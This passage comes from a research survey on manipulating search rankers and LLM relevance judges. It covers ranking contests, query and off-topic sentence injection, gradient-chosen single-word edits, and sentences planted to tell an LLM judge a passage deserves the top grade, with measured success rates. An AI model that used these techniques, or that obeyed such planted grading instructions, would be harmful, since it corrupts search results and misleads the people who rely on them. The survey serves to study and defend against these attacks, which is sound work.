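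In later student contests, which Kurland and Tennenholtz describe, Goren and colleagues chose the winning document themselves. When they ranked a short document first, students shortened theirs. When the top document covered only one aspect of the query, the other documents drifted towards that aspect. When it was relevant but lacked the query words, students used those words less. When it contained the query words but wasn't relevant, the number of relevant documents fell over the rounds. This is stronger evidence than the earlier contest gives, because the researchers chose the top document and could observe the effect.

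It is harder to tell whether the same thing happens on the web. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) examined old snapshots of web pages and found that the highly ranked pages for a query grew more alike over time. But Kurland and Tennenholtz point out that the pages could have changed for reasons unrelated to those queries.

### Language models copied too

Student contests are slow to organise, and each new ranker requires a new contest. Goren and colleagues had already entered a simple program that swapped passages between documents, and its documents ranked higher on average than the students' did. Bardas and colleagues (2025) replaced such programs with prompted language models and looked for the prompts that raised a document's rank most. One of the two best prompts gives the model the full rankings from the last two rounds. The other contains pairs of documents from the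 last three rounds and indicates which of each pair ranked higher. Neither prompt describes how the ranker works.

Simulators such as LEMSS (2025) and CSP (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) let language models play every author. *CSP* ran 30-round contests on 30 queries with commercial intent, using the two prompts from Bardas and colleagues. Four or five copies of the same model competed, each with a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, and were told to stay close to their original document. The main results come from versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

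The simulator's developers compared its contests with one from *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025), in which four students competed per query over seven rounds. Both used E5, a dense retriever, as the ranker. Winning documents became more alike over the rounds in all the contests. The models' documents were more similar overall than the students', and the developers conclude that models copy the winner even more than people do.

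That conclusion is less certain than the finding that both copy. By round seven, the students had an average of 3.8 different documents per query out of a possible four, and the models had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt. The students' winning documents also started less alike than the models' but converged faster. Several copies of one model would probably write similar text even if they never saw each other's work. Gemma's five-player contests are better evidence of heavy copying, since they ended with only about 2.5 different documents per query.

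Changing the ranker affected the contests less than changing the model or the prompt. Llama's contests looked much the same under E5, Contriever (another dense retriever) and BM25. They should have differed more if the models had been finding each ranker's particular weaknesses, so the models seem to have mostly imitated whichever document ranked first. Stronger models, or agents trained by reinforcement learning on a ranker's scores, might behave differently.

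### What a rise in rank proves

A student's document can become more similar to the winner's and rise in the ranking without the student having exploited the ranker. The student may have copied the winner's clear explanation, which makes the document better, or its six mentions of the query, which may only raise the score.

CSP gives some evidence that copying can help readers. In one version of the contest, Llama was prompted not to copy other players. Its documents were more distinct, but human annotators gave the top ones lower grades for both quality and relevance in most rounds. Mordo and colleagues suggest that the ban kept players from learning from documents that were ranked first partly because they were relevant. The differences were small, and annotators often disagreed. Copying had the opposite effect in the contest with the planted irrelevant winner, so whether it helps seems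 to depend on what players copy.

Separating the two requires relevance grades for the same document before and after an edit, assigned independently of the ranker. The CSP annotators graded only the top document in every second round. In the comparison with students, their grades showed no clear trend in relevance, although the authors kept editing to win. Those edits may have gamed the ranker, or first place may have passed between equally relevant documents.

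In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) found that a language model was better at raising a document's rank when the ranker used the same model than when it used a different one. An edit that only made the document more relevant should raise its rank about equally under any competent ranker. At least part of the gain therefore seems to be specific to the ranker, though two models could also legitimately differ in how they score relevance.

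The contests also leave out much of what real authors face. A 150-word document is easy to copy whole and has little room for the extra sections that an owner might cut in the example from Ben Basat and colleagues. Every contestant knows the single query their document will be ranked for, whereas a real page has to rank for many wordings, and an edit that helps with one may hurt with another. Nachimovsky and colleagues note that, in earlier work, more variation in the queries made an equilibrium unattainable.

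Contestants also care only about ranking first. A hotel owner wants bookings, so a page that ranks first but drives guests away is a failure. The 2017 student contest dealt with this by penalising keyword stuffing, which kept the documents readable but means the results can't show how high a student could have ranked by stuffing keywords.

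## Tests on ordinary passages: word overlap, length and position

In the ranking contests, an edit usually changed many things about a document at once, so nobody could trace a rise in rank to one cue. In a simpler test, without competing authors, researchers give a ranker two passages for the same query that differ in only one property and record which scores higher. If the passage with more query words scores higher in thousands of such pairs, the extra words are probably the reason.

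### Comparing two passages

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *ABNIRML*, describe three ways to get the pairs. Researchers can search a collection for two passages of equal length, one with more query words than the other. They can edit a passage, for example by shuffling its words, and compare it with the original. Or they can borrow pairs from a dataset with another purpose, such as news articles and their summaries. Each pair then gets a value:

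$$\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)>\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)<-\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *R* is the ranker's score, and the result is the average over all pairs. An average of +0.5 can mean either that the ranker preferred *d*₁ in half the pairs and had no clear preference in the rest, or that it preferred *d*₁ in three-quarters of the pairs and *d*₂ in the rest.

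The threshold δ excludes score differences too small to matter. For each ranker, it is the median gap between neighbouring scores in the top ten results on DL19, so a difference above δ is big enough to move a passage past its neighbour about half the time. A paired test can show that a cue affects the score, but not how many places an author could gain by using it. That depends on how close the competing passages' scores are, which the method doesn't measure.

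When two passages from a collection mention Sauron a different number of times, they also differ in what they say about him, so the count may not explain why the ranker scores them differently. Editing a single passage avoids this problem, but the edited text may be unlike anything the ranker saw in training.

### Rules that BERT broke

The first tests of this kind used rules that researchers had written for ranking formulas before neural rankers existed, such as giving a higher score to a document that contains a query word more often. Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, tested nine of these rules on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training it on web documents. An older word-counting formula followed the rule about repeated words in 99% of pairs, and DistilBERT in 61%. On seven of the other rules, DistilBERT scored between 39% and 51%, close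 to chance. When the researchers added a second copy of a document's text to the end of it, which shouldn't lower its score under the rules, DistilBERT almost always preferred the original. Yet its rankings were about 40% better than the older formula's on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality.

This makes it hard to claim that BERT rankers only count words. But the rules were an unreliable guide to relevance. Among pairs that included a document labelled relevant, the rule about repeated words matched the human label 91% of the time, while the rule favouring documents whose query words are close together matched it only 18% of the time. Câmara and Hauff also counted every difference in score, however small, which pushes agreement with the rules towards 50% when a ranker scores both documents almost equally.

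With the threshold in place, MacAvaney and colleagues found that rankers clearly favoured passages with more query words. Among DL19 passages of equal length, BM25 averaged +1.00, a BERT cross-encoder +0.54, and the larger of two monoT5 rerankers +0.53. They then compared passages that were matched on query words but had different human relevance grades. BM25 did not favour the more relevant passage (−0.03), but BERT (+0.34) and monoT5 (+0.53) often did.

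Adding words that match a query doesn't always raise a passage's score. MacAvaney and colleagues used a language model to write four queries that each passage might answer, and added them to the passage. BM25 tended to score the longer version higher (+0.34), while BERT (−0.22) and monoT5 (−0.60) tended to score the original higher. Adding an off-topic sentence at the end tended to raise the scores of both neural models, which is puzzling given the tests with planted text.

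### When the wrong passage shares more words

The pairs above show an average preference, but a ranker might still put the right passage first when it matters. In *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked at the mistakes rerankers make on real questions. They tested six models: a commercial reranker from Cohere, three downloadable ones (BGE and two from Jina), and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both prompted to order a list of passages.

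The questions came from three datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) has 3,759 real search queries, each with an average of 16 passages from one Wikipedia page. LitQA2 has 124 questions about biomedical papers, with an average of 145 passages each. DRUID has 875 claims that fact-checkers had examined, each with two to five passages from the web, and a passage counts as right if it settles whether the claim is true.

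To find out when shared words mislead a reranker, Hagström and colleagues calculated for each question

$$D_{\text{BM25}}=\max_{\text{right}}\text{BM25}(q,p)-\max_{\text{wrong}}\text{BM25}(q,p)$$

If this number is negative, some wrong passage matches the question's words better than any right one does. The last column of the table covers the one-fifth of DRUID claims for which the number is below −0.5. Each figure in the table is the percentage of questions for which the reranker put a right passage first.

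| Reranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, wrong passage shares more words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 46 | 67 | 66 | 0 |
| Cohere | 65 | 76 | 68 | 10 |
| BGE | 68 | 78 | 73 | 24 |
| Jina turbo | 56 | 61 | 69 | 13 |
| Jina base | 68 | 65 | 65 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 51 | 72 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 50 | 73 | 32 |

On NQ, every neural reranker beat BM25 by at least 10 points. On DRUID, the best ones beat it by only 7, and their first choices agreed with BM25's scores more often than with the human labels. (The GPT-4o models' poor results on LitQA2 probably come from the long lists, which they had to process in pieces.)

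BM25 scores zero in the last column because that column contains only claims that BM25 gets wrong. Each claim has at most five passages, at least one of them right, so picking at random would succeed at least 20% of the time. Cohere and both Jina models did worse than that on these claims. On the remaining four-fifths of the claims, all six rerankers scored between 77% and 85%, against 83% for BM25, so they added almost nothing to word matching.

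BGE's success rate also fell on the other two datasets when a wrong passage had a clear advantage in shared words, from 85% to 31% on NQ and from 92% to 47% on LitQA2.

This is strong evidence that rerankers fail where word overlap favours a wrong passage, though it doesn't prove that the overlap causes all of the failures. A right passage may share few words with the question because it never names its subject, and a human reader might miss it too. Hagström and colleagues tested this by putting the page's title in front of each passage. On NQ, the four smaller rerankers improved by 8 to 13 points, while GPT-4o didn't change. All the passages for an NQ question come from the same page and get the same title, so the title's words can't have favoured the right one, and the rerankers seem to have lacked context. On DRUID, where many titles were missing or wrong, the gain was at most 4 points.

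Short explanations of context written by GPT-4o mini helped the same four models on NQ, by 4 to 7 points, but made all six worse on LitQA2. Changing the query helped most on DRUID. The main test used the bare claim as the query, and a page that repeats a claim is arguably a reasonable result for that. When the query named the person who made the claim and asked if it was accurate, GPT-4o rose from 73% to 83% and GPT-4o mini from 72% to 79%, but Cohere gained only one point. Some of the GPT-4o models' apparent word matching was therefore a misunderstanding of the task.

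Results on DRUID may also overstate the problem. Its makers used Cohere's reranker to collect the passages, so a neural model had already ranked the wrong ones highly.

### Short passages, early mentions and exact names

Hagström and colleagues could only use existing passages unchanged. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built their own from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts. They therefore knew which sentence held the answer and could move it, remove it or shorten the text around it. They made 250 pairs for each test and ran them on six dense retrievers, not on rerankers.

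| Test | Passage the retrievers preferred | Other passage | Size of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by text that doesn't name the subject | Among the strongest |
| Position | Answer sentence first | Answer sentence last | Among the strongest |
| Exact name | Subject's name as in the question | A longer form of the name | *t* of 13 to 17 |
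| Repetition | Answer plus two sentences that name the subject | Answer plus two that don't | Weaker |
| Combination | Subject's name twice, then a sentence about it with no answer | Answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences | *t* of 33 to 42, preferred in at least 97% of pairs |

The *t*-statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. It grows with the number of pairs, so a large *t* shows that an effect is consistent but not necessarily that it is big. Dividing *t* by the square root of the number of pairs, 250, removes the influence of sample size. The effect of an exact name is then between 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations of the score differences, and the combined effect is between 2.1 and 2.7. These effects are large by the usual statistical standards, but they can't be converted into places in a ranking.

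In the combined test, one question is who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The retrievers ranked a text that gives the title twice and then mentions the game's mixed reviews above a text that names the publisher, Ubisoft. This is a mistake, since the text with the answer would probably get a 2 on the TREC scale and the other a 1. But the text with the answer is very unusual, because it surrounds the sentence about Ubisoft with facts about a town in Nigeria, and few real pages combine such unrelated subjects.

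Before running these tests, Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 ordinary retrieval failures. Long documents contributed to 33 of them, literal matching to 11, repetition to 6 and position to 2. Position rarely caused failures in this small sample, although it is a strong cue in the controlled pairs.

They suggest that irrelevant text makes the answer count for less in a longer passage's single vector. A cross-encoder makes no separate vector for the passage, so it might avoid this. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, did a little better on the combined test, but still chose the passage with the answer in only 7.6% of pairs. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever trained for questions that need reasoning, did so in only 8.0%.

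The evidence on length is mixed for rerankers. MacAvaney and colleagues found that BERT and monoT5 had almost no preference between short and long DL19 passages with the same relevance grade. In news, BERT preferred one-sentence BBC summaries to the full articles (+0.49) but preferred full *Daily Mail* articles to their summaries (−0.26). The extra text in an article is mostly about its subject, while Fayyaz and colleagues added only sentences that didn't mention the subject. An author who cuts a page down to its main point may therefore gain from removing irrelevant text, not from making the page shorter.

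### Large language models as rerankers

Larger models don't simply reproduce BM25's rankings. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) compares three LLM rerankers with BM25 on fixed sets of passages about the same topic. The models' rankings differed from BM25's and had lower lexical coverage. Word overlap could still have a smaller effect, such as changing a passage's rank when someone repeats a query word in it.

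Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025), in *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, tested for such an effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a query and two passages, the model picks the more relevant passage, and many such choices produce a ranking. They compared the original model with versions they had trained on MS MARCO data, using queries and passages in the same language and in different languages.

When the query and passage were in the same language, relevant passages shared an average of 0.9 more words with the query than irrelevant ones. When the languages differed, they shared 0.2 more. The English-trained version ranked better on queries where this difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.28 within a language and 0.18 across languages. Both correlations are weak, and they don't prove a bias, because queries whose answers use the same words may be easier.

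The better evidence comes from an experiment by Mao and colleagues. GPT-5 wrote 200 test cases, each with a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant passage. Only the irrelevant passage shared keywords with the query. The original Llama model chose correctly every time, but after training on English relevance data it made 62 mistakes. When GPT-5 rewrote the irrelevant passages without the shared keywords, half of the mistakes disappeared. The keywords probably caused those mistakes, but the rest must have had another cause.

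So the training appears to have introduced the weakness, though it also improved the model's ranking of real English queries. Its score there rose from 51 to 72 on a measure that is higher when a relevant passage ranks nearer the top. The synthetic passages differ from the training data, which could explain part of the loss. The experiment didn't cover pairs in different languages.

Mao and colleagues also trained versions of the model on text with about half the words swapped for words in other languages, so that queries and passages shared fewer words. The version trained with swaps only in the queries made 20 mistakes, and the version with swaps in both queries and passages made 11. The second version scored less than a point higher than the English-trained one at ranking across languages, and about 3.5 points lower at ranking within a language.

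## Tests with planted query words and off-topic sentences

Most passages in the tests above might have come from an honest writer. In query injection, an attacker pastes the query into a passage that doesn't answer it, such as a question about Sauron into a passage about garden furniture. In sentence injection, the attacker adds an off-topic sentence to a passage that does answer the query. Researchers have tested both attacks on retrievers, rerankers and LLM relevance judges.

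### Pasting in the query

The most detailed results come from Tamber and Lin, who tested five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM judges on the queries in DL19 and DL20. For each query, they took five random passages from MS MARCO and made five more from randomly chosen words. They inserted the whole query, or only its keywords, one to three times at the start, middle or end of each passage. The attacker has to know the query in advance, which is realistic for a popular search but less so for an unusual one.

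The table gives the percentage of trials in which a random passage ranked first after Tamber and Lin put the query at its start.

| Ranker | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM (reranker) | 13.0 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| monoT5-base (reranker) | 7.6 | 23.1 | 29.3 |
| monoT5-large (reranker) | 4.5 | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| RankT5-base (reranker) | 1.9 | 10.9 | 15.7 |
| BGE-large (retriever) | 0.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
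| E5, trained on search data (retriever) | 0.0 | 9.9 | 20.4 |

For the rerankers, the second copy added more than the third, much as repeated words lose value in BM25. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff found a BM25-like computation inside the same MiniLM model, which fits this pattern. The gains could also level off because the remaining queries have stronger competing passages.

Planting only the query's keywords worked about half as well on MiniLM as planting the full query. Three copies of the keywords put the passage first in 13% of trials, so the query's small words and word order seem to help too.

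Requiring the planted passage to rank first is a strict test, since a RAG system usually reads several passages. MiniLM ranked the planted passage in its top five in 37% of trials with one copy of the query and in 51% of trials with three copies.

The passage also has to get onto the reranker's shortlist. That is fairly easy if BM25 does the first search, but harder with a dense retriever if there is only a single copy. Four of the five retrievers put such a passage in their top five in fewer than 5% of trials, although a shortlist of 100 would include more. With three copies, all five did so in 34–47% of trials, even against the whole collection.

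Scrambled passages often did better than coherent ones. With one copy of the query added, a scrambled passage ranked first in 16.7% of monoT5-large trials, compared with 4.5% for a random coherent passage. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query has more influence when the rest of the text has no coherent subject, though MiniLM showed the opposite. Meaningless text is easier to detect, for example with the word-sequence measure that Ntoulas and colleagues used on web pages in 2006.

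Rerankers are much easier to game with a passage that is already on the right subject. Tamber and Lin took passages that a model had ranked fifth and added the query once at the start. The passage rose to first place in 71% of trials with monoT5-large and 55% with BGE-large. This test is closer to what a hotel owner might try, but the higher ranking is less clearly an error, because some of these passages may have deserved first place anyway.

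The results also depend heavily on the collection. With one copy of the query at the start of a random passage, monoT5-large put the passage first in these shares of trials:

| Collection | Type of query | First place (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DL19 and DL20 | Web searches | 4–5 |
| TREC-COVID | Questions about the pandemic | 15 |
| NFCorpus | Medical searches | 51 |
| FiQA | Questions about finance | 75 |
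| SciFact | Scientific claims | 85 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Claims about the climate | 99 |

Tamber and Lin point out that the queries in the last two collections are claims. Pasting a claim into a passage at least makes the passage assert it, but pasting in a question doesn't answer the question. That can't explain the result for FiQA, whose queries are questions. Another possible reason is that a question in a small specialist collection may have only one or two good passages to compete with, while the DL queries have many. The low rates on DL19 and DL20 may therefore understate the risk for a company that searches its own files.

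### Early text has more influence

A pasted query usually helped a passage most with the rerankers when it was placed at the start, and an off-topic sentence did the least damage at the end.

| Reranker | Query at start / middle / end: first place (%) | Off-topic sentence at start / middle / end: top five (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 5.6 / 2.3 | 62.5 / 84.1 / 92.6 |
| monoT5-base | 7.6 / 3.7 / 0.0 | 57.3 / 84.7 / 96.9 |
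| monoT5-large | 4.5 / 2.3 / 0.2 | 42.1 / 77.1 / 88.0 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 4.5 / 2.5 | 74.4 / 85.4 / 97.3 |

Both patterns make sense if rerankers, like the dense retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, give more weight to the opening of a passage than to the rest. Some models were exceptions. RankT5 ranked the passage first most often when the query was in the middle, and a version of E5 with no training on search data did so most often when the query came last (22% of trials, against 7% at the start).

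In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) give further evidence from the same MiniLM reranker. They used a language model to write sentences meant to raise a document's rank, tried each sentence in several positions and kept the best position. For 5,000 documents that had ranked between 51st and 100th, the best position was the start in 3,134 cases and after the first sentence in 961. Later positions were best even less often, but many MS MARCO passages have only three or four sentences, so those positions weren't always available.

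*Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (2024) examines where an advertiser could put promotional text in a relevant document. The promotion lowered the document's rank, but by less when it came later in the text.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

monoT5-large has more than three times as many parameters as monoT5-base. It ranked a random passage with one pasted query first less often than the base model did, but it ranked a scrambled one first more often (16.7% against 10.5%). BGE-large resisted pasted queries slightly better than BGE-base in random passages, yet it put a relevant passage with an off-topic sentence at the start in its top five far more often (56% against 34%).

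All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and a newer one did not clearly do better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested a reranker built from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba. Before it was trained to resist these attacks, the reranker put passages with an inserted query first in 3.1% of trials. In the 2025 experiment, the averages over the three positions were 7.0% for MiniLM, 3.8% for monoT5-base and 2.3% for monoT5-large. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 trials used passages that TREC assessors had graded 0, and a language model worked the query into some of them.

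An earlier experiment by Parry and colleagues suggests that a reranker's size can change which inserted words raise a document's rank. They took a word from the fixed template in which monoT5 receives each query and document, repeated it inside documents without using any words from the query, and had monoT5 rerank BM25's top 1,000 candidates. In the base model, five copies at the start of a document moved it up by an average of 64 places on DL19 and 51 on DL20. In the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, the word gave no meaningful gain in any position. BM25 was unaffected because it scores only query words.

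But in the largest model, a synonym of the template word, repeated five times, still moved documents up by 42 places on DL19 and 50 on DL20. A control word that doesn't occur in the template worked about as well as the template word in the base model and far better in the smallest one, so the template can't fully explain the effect. Most of the movement happened far down the list, and documents that already ranked highly moved little.

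### A single added word

A much smaller edit can change a document's rank too. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, add just one word, which they choose by turning each of the query's *k* words into a vector and taking the average:

$$\mathbf{v}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{v}(q_i)$$

They then pick the word whose vector is closest in direction to this average. The simplest version of the attack puts that word at the start of the document. Another version replaces the most similar word in the document with it. The strongest version finds 20 promising positions using the reranker's internal gradients, which indicate where a change would affect the ranking most, and keeps the one with the highest score.

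| Edit | BERT reranker, DL19 / DL20 (%) | monoT5-base, DL19 / DL20 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word at the start | 57 / 44 | 57 / 50 |
| Word swapped for a similar one | 38 / 31 | 54 / 46 |
| Word at the best of 20 positions | 91 / 87 | 65 / 59 |

The percentages count any rise in rank, even by one place, in a list of 100. The average gain was 4 to 9 places for a word at the start and 8 to 13 for a word in the best position. Karmakar and colleagues didn't run the same test with an unrelated word, so it's hard to tell how much of the movement comes from the word's meaning. Achieving the 91% requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary page owner lacks unless the search engine uses a public model.

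Documents that started around 40th to 80th place were the easiest to move. A reader would never notice a rise from 60th to 50th, but it could save a document from being dropped if the next stage of the system keeps only the top 50. *One word at a time* (2020) describes the opposite attack, which pushes a top-ranked document down by changing as few words as possible.

### Off-topic sentences in good passages

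To test sentence injection, Tamber and Lin took the passage that each model ranked first and added a random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO. They ranked the altered copy against the original, so it could come first only if the extra sentence raised its score. With the sentence at the end, the altered copy came first in 7% of trials for MiniLM, 17% for monoT5-base and 23% for E5.

An irrelevant sentence usually lowers the score slightly. MS MARCO passages average 58 words, so an extra sentence changes the text noticeably, yet the altered copy still reached MiniLM's top five in 93% of trials. An attacker can therefore add an advertisement or a false claim to a copy of someone else's good answer and still have it rank highly.

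The 2026 study by Tamber and colleagues directly measured how often an off-topic sentence raised the score of a passage that assessors had given the top grade. The score rose in 21% of trials for the Qwen3 reranker and 31% for a dense retriever based on E5. MacAvaney and colleagues found a stronger effect, possibly because they took their sentences from passages that a search had returned for the same query but assessors had rejected. Those sentences probably shared some of the query's subject.

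Hateful sentences did not lower a passage's rank any more than harmless ones of similar length. RankT5 placed passages with a hateful sentence at the start in its top five in 90% of trials, compared with 81% for random sentences. This is to be expected, since the models were trained only to judge relevance, not to penalise abuse.

Tamber and Lin also asked GPT-4o to write relevant passages and inserted the off-topic sentence into them. MiniLM's first-place rate rose from 0.4% to between 36% and 41%, depending on passage length. Most of that increase probably comes from the set-up, because a newly written passage doesn't have to outrank a clean original in the collection. The top-five rate is a fairer comparison, and it rose only from 63% to between 69% and 77%.

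### LLM judges make a different mistake

GPT-4o almost never accepted a random passage because the query had been pasted into it. Across all positions and passage types, Tamber and Lin found that it gave a top grade to at most one such passage in 500. But when a relevant passage began with an added off-topic sentence, GPT-4o gave the top grade in 53% of trials and one of the top two grades in 98%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the top grade in 23%.

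Only the top grades are clear errors here. Two other results are harder to explain. GPT-4o gave more top grades when the stray sentence came first (53%) than when it came last (31%), and slightly more with two stray sentences than with one (56%).

The problem was partly the prompt, which had no instructions for handling unrelated material. When Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give the top grade to a passage with random content, the share of these passages that got the top grade fell from about 42% to about 10%, averaged over all positions and numbers of sentences. But with the new prompt, GPT-4o agreed less with human assessors on ordinary passages. Its average error on DL19 rose from 0.56 to 0.64 of a grade.

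GPT-4o's resistance to pasted queries seems to conflict with *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025). This study tested nine language models with three prompts. In one test, the researchers inserted each query into a passage of 100 random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of these meaningless texts. Scattering the query's words among the random ones misled it less often.

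The prompt matters, because GPT-4 made fewer such errors with the two longer prompts. But it can't explain why the studies disagree, since Tamber and Lin reused the simplest one. The main difference between the studies is the model. GPT-4o also made few of these errors when Alaofi and colleagues tested it, especially when the surrounding text was nonsense.

The type of passage matters too. Alaofi and colleagues found that all nine models made larger errors on real passages that a search system had returned for the query but that didn't answer it. After the query was inserted, GPT-4 mostly gave these passages a 1, which a passage on a neighbouring subject may well deserve. Tamber and Lin found a similar pattern when they put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2. GPT-4o raised the grade to 3 in 46% of cases and lowered it in about 6%. It can evidently identify a passage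 about furniture as irrelevant to Sauron, but a pasted query can still change its grade when relevance is less clear.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the query's words from its meaning. They took passages that both human assessors and the judge had graded as non-relevant, and put one of three sentences at the start:

| Added sentence | Typical grades from four small models |
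| --- | --- |
| An answer that uses none of the query's words | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| A sentence that lists the query's words and says nothing about them | Higher than before for some models, mostly 0 for Qwen3 8B |
| The query itself | Mostly 3 for Gemma 3 4B, much lower for Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B |

Gemma, a small Google model, gave similar grades to a real answer and to a bare list of the query's words, which is strong evidence that it relies on the words themselves. Yu and colleagues also interpret the low grades for real answers as a failure to recognise relevance without shared words. This is less convincing, because a one-sentence answer followed by an irrelevant passage should get a 2 on the TREC scale.

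*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, July 2026) found a smaller effect in two somewhat larger models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers inserted the query into passages from the 2022 TREC track and counted how often each model overrated a passage's relevance. The false-positive rate rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3.

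Translating the inserted query into seven other languages didn't remove the effect. With the query in Vietnamese, the rates were 31% and 36%. A translated query shares few words with the original, so these judges can't have relied only on matching words. They seem to have given credit for the question's presence, whatever its language.

### Text addressed to the judge

An attacker can also address an LLM judge directly, for example by adding a sentence that says the passage deserves the top grade. Alaofi and colleagues found that such a sentence had less effect than pasted query words, and that it had no effect on most of the larger models when the passage was nonsense. In the two models Vo and colleagues tested, English instructions raised the false-positive rate to 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen3, well above the rates for pasted queries. The two studies used different wording and different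 models, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

Some models current in late 2026 appear to treat notes to the evaluator as a warning sign. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) covers judges that grade answers to questions rather than search results. The accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku rose from 75% to 88% when the researchers inserted such a note into an answer, which suggests that the model counted the note against that answer.

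Pasted keywords are harder to treat this way, because honest texts contain them too. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) includes texts that use the right regulatory phrases even though the company's practice hasn't changed. These texts misled a judge built on GPT-OSS-120B, while a judge from another model family reached materially different verdicts on them.

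## What happens inside a reranker when a query word is repeated

The tests described so far show that repeating a query's words in a passage can raise its score, but not which calculations in the model are responsible. In *Pathway to Relevance*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) looked for those calculations in MiniLM, the small cross-encoder used in many of the injection tests. (The study mentioned earlier that traced a BM25-like computation is the first version of this work.) In one example, they added the word "Quebec" to the end of the passage "Quebec is a small city in Canada." and traced how this affected the score.

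### Attention heads and the shared stream

MiniLM's input is a start marker, the query, a separator and the passage. Each token starts with a vector of 384 numbers from the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each of the 30,522 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Twelve layers then update the vectors in turn, and a classifier turns the start marker's final vector into the relevance score. The extra "Quebec" can therefore affect the score only if information about it reaches the start marker's vector.

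Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token *i*, a head calculates a raw value *z* for every token *j* in the input and turns these values into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}$$

The head then adds a weighted mix of information from the other tokens to token *i*'s vector. Each layer has twelve heads, followed by a feed-forward network that changes each token's vector separately. Heads and feed-forward networks add to the vectors without overwriting them, so a later head can use what an earlier head added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

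### Path patching

A head may put a lot of weight on "Quebec" without affecting the score, because later layers may ignore its output. To find out whether a head affects the score, researchers use patching, which means copying the head's output from one run of the model into another. Patching requires two nearly identical inputs, here the original passage (the baseline) and the one with the extra "Quebec" (the perturbed passage). Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff add a filler word such as "a" to the baseline so that both passages have the same length (*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, 2024). The MiniLM study builds on their data.

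In the simpler form, activation patching, the patched output can influence the score through any later part of the model. Path patching isolates the direct route from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the baseline and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the perturbed passage and save those outputs too.
3. Run it on the baseline again, but give the sender its output from the perturbed run. Hold everything else at its baseline value except the receiver, which recalculates. Save the receiver's new value.
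4. Run it on the baseline once more with the receiver's new value in place, and measure the change in the score.

If the score moves towards that of the perturbed passage, the sender passes information about the extra "Quebec" directly to the receiver. Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the score, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on down to the embedding matrix. They also ran this search with a related word in place of the repeated one, such as "Toronto" at the end of the Quebec passage.

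### The circuit in MiniLM

They found three groups of heads. In the table, 10.1 means head 1 of layer 10, with both counts starting at zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching | 13 heads, with at least one in each of layers 0 to 8 | Link query words to the same or similar words in the passage |
| Query contextualisation | 8.10, 9.11 | Spread information from the query's rarest words to its other words |
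| Relevance scoring | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | Pass the result from the query words to the start marker |

In the matching heads, the weight between a query token and a passage token tends to be higher when their meanings are more similar. The correlation averages 0.50, compared with 0.13 in other heads. To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with average values. This lowered the average score of passages with a repeated query word from 5.1 to −4.4.

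To test for diminishing returns, they had GPT-4o write five sentences about a query's subject, each beginning with a pronoun, as in "It is in Canada. It is fun." Then they replaced the pronoun with the subject's name, one sentence at a time. In most matching heads, the weight on the name rose sharply with the first mention and only slightly with each later one, much as a word's contribution levels off in BM25.

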